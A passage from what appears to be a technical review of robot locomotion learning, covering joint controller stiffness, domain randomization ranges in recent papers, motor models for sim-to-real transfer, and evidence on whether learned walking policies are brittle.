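The gentle policy is now built into the motor, so with b = 1 the system is stable even if the policy does nothing. With the motor at half strength, x grows slowly, and the policy has much more time to react. A real joint controller measures joint angles rather than the torso's tilt, so it can't balance every body by itself. But it can make standing easy. Reda and colleagues' walker learned to stand still by holding constant target angles.

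Higher stiffness can make a policy perform worse. If the ground stops a leg 0.2 radians short of its target, the controller applies 8 newton-metres of torque at k_p = 40 and 32 at k_p = 160. Xie and colleagues found that at the lower gain the joints stayed far from their targets and the policy in effect used the targets to choose forces, so their successful policy behaved more like a torque policy than its design suggests. At k_p = 160, the joints followed their targets closely, and the robot coped badly when a foot landed earlier or later than expected.

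Direct torque commands can also work on real hardware. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that sent torques to a robot arm 200 times per second, and the arm turned a block to the right position in 85.7% of 35 trials. But an arm bolted to a table can't fall, so this doesn't show that torque policies would transfer to a running robot.

### Current practice

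Most recent legged-robot work randomizes physics and usually adds pushes. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) explains that if a policy works in enough different simulated environments, the real world will hopefully resemble one of them.

MuJoCo Playground is a free library of simulated robots for training policies that will run on hardware. Its walking policies send target angles to joint controllers of the same form as Laikago's. Zakka and colleagues randomize ground friction, payload, sensor noise, and hard-to-measure properties such as each part's centre of mass and the calibration of the joints. Their policies ran on the Go1 quadruped and on three humanoids (the Berkeley Humanoid, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1) without training on the robots. A Go1 recovered from a kick while moving at about 2 metres per second, and a separate policy got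 the robot up from arbitrary fallen poses. Zakka and colleagues support their results for the walking robots with descriptions and videos rather than counts of falls.

Some recent papers publish their exact ranges. The table compares those for an arm-equipped quadruped in *ODYSSEY* (2025) with those for humanoids in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), *SSR* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The pushes are sudden changes in horizontal velocity.

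| Work | Friction | Change in mass | Largest push in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODYSSEY* | 0.4–2.0 | body, −5 to +5 kg | 0.5 m/s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | 0.3–1.6 | torso, −1 to +2 kg | 0.5 m/s |
| *SSR* | 0.2–1.25 | body, −2 to +12.5 kg | 0.4 m/s |
| *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* | 0.3–1.6 | hands, 0 to +1 kg | 0.5 m/s |

The friction ranges and pushes are similar, but the changes in mass differ. Motor properties vary less. *SSR* changes motor strength by 20% and the joint controllers' gains by 10%. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) randomizes physics in much more detail, varying even gravity and the size of the robot's feet.

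Starting poses are often less extreme than in the wide-start experiments. *HoloMotion-1* shifts each joint by up to 0.1 radians, the same as HalfCheetah's reset noise, and also varies the body's tilt and starting velocity. *ODYSSEY* multiplies the starting joint angles by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

A list of randomization ranges doesn't show which ones a robot needs, and experiments that isolate one range on real hardware seem to be rare. Some designers choose ranges for a specific reason. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomizes joint friction for the humanoid Atlas R1 because the robot's ankle mechanism tends to stick, which is close to what Xie and colleagues recommended. It also begins training on flat ground so that rough terrain doesn't spoil the gait's style.

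Better motor models are still an alternative to some of this randomization. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports significant trouble moving policies to a Go1 until the simulator included a neural network that imitates the real motors. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fit a simpler model to each robot. They hang the robot in the air, move all its joints at gradually increasing frequencies for 20 to 60 seconds, and search for the simulator settings that best reproduce the motion. Each joint has four settings (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in its angle), and one delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with twelve joints has 49 settings.

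They then trained their policies without randomizing the robot's own dynamics, and the policies transferred to three main robots and ten others. This extends the Laikago result to many more robots. But training still included pushes, varied ground friction and varied terrain, so it doesn't show that a policy can transfer without any variety in training. In the Minitaur experiments, pushes had much the same effect as varied physics.

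A good model of the original robot doesn't cover later changes to it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, argue that randomizing physics over a fixed range makes the designer choose between a cautious policy and one that may fail badly outside the range. They collect data from the robot under its new conditions, use the data to update a learned model of the physics, and continue training the policy inside that model. They report competitive results for a two-legged robot that carried 80% of its own weight, and on an oiled floor.

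The data for training the learned physics model has to come from several policies, including earlier versions and some with added noise. Dai and colleagues explain that a single policy covers only a narrow set of states and actions, and that the model makes plausible but wrong predictions outside that set. The model therefore has the same weakness as a policy trained from a narrow range of starting states.

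### Robot successes and the claim of brittleness

The Laikago result is the strongest evidence here against the broad claim that learned locomotion is brittle. A policy trained on one simulated body, without pushes or slopes, enabled a real robot to carry 8 to 10 kg and to walk up and down slopes. This also challenges the view that a policy must train on varied physics to handle altered physics.

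The Laikago result is much weaker evidence about Hopper or Walker2d. Laikago has four legs, and Ant, the four-legged body in the relay test, was also the hardest to topple. The reward made Laikago follow a moderate gait instead of running as fast as possible, so the policy had no reason to give up balance for speed. Xie and colleagues expect a larger gap for running and jumping. They also did not start the robot in strange poses, which was the change that made Reda and colleagues' walkers fall.

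The measures of success also differ, and ten seconds of balance is an easier standard than keeping most of a high return. Tan and colleagues ran only the best three of every 100 controllers, so their results describe selected policies rather than typical ones.

The recent robots are even weaker evidence against the claim, because their training usually includes pushes and varied physics. When such a robot recovers from a shove, it may be repeating what it learned in training. Policies in the 2017 experiment could also learn to recover when their training was more varied.

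Real robots have also failed after narrow training. Raffin and colleagues' quadruped failed with its SAC policy, and Peng and colleagues' Laikago failed on most movements. Xie and colleagues' own robot fell after they removed one velocity measurement from the policy's inputs. Someone could test how much the joint controller and reference gait contribute by adding them one at a time to Walker2d, keeping the narrow starts and fixed physics, and repeating the push tests.
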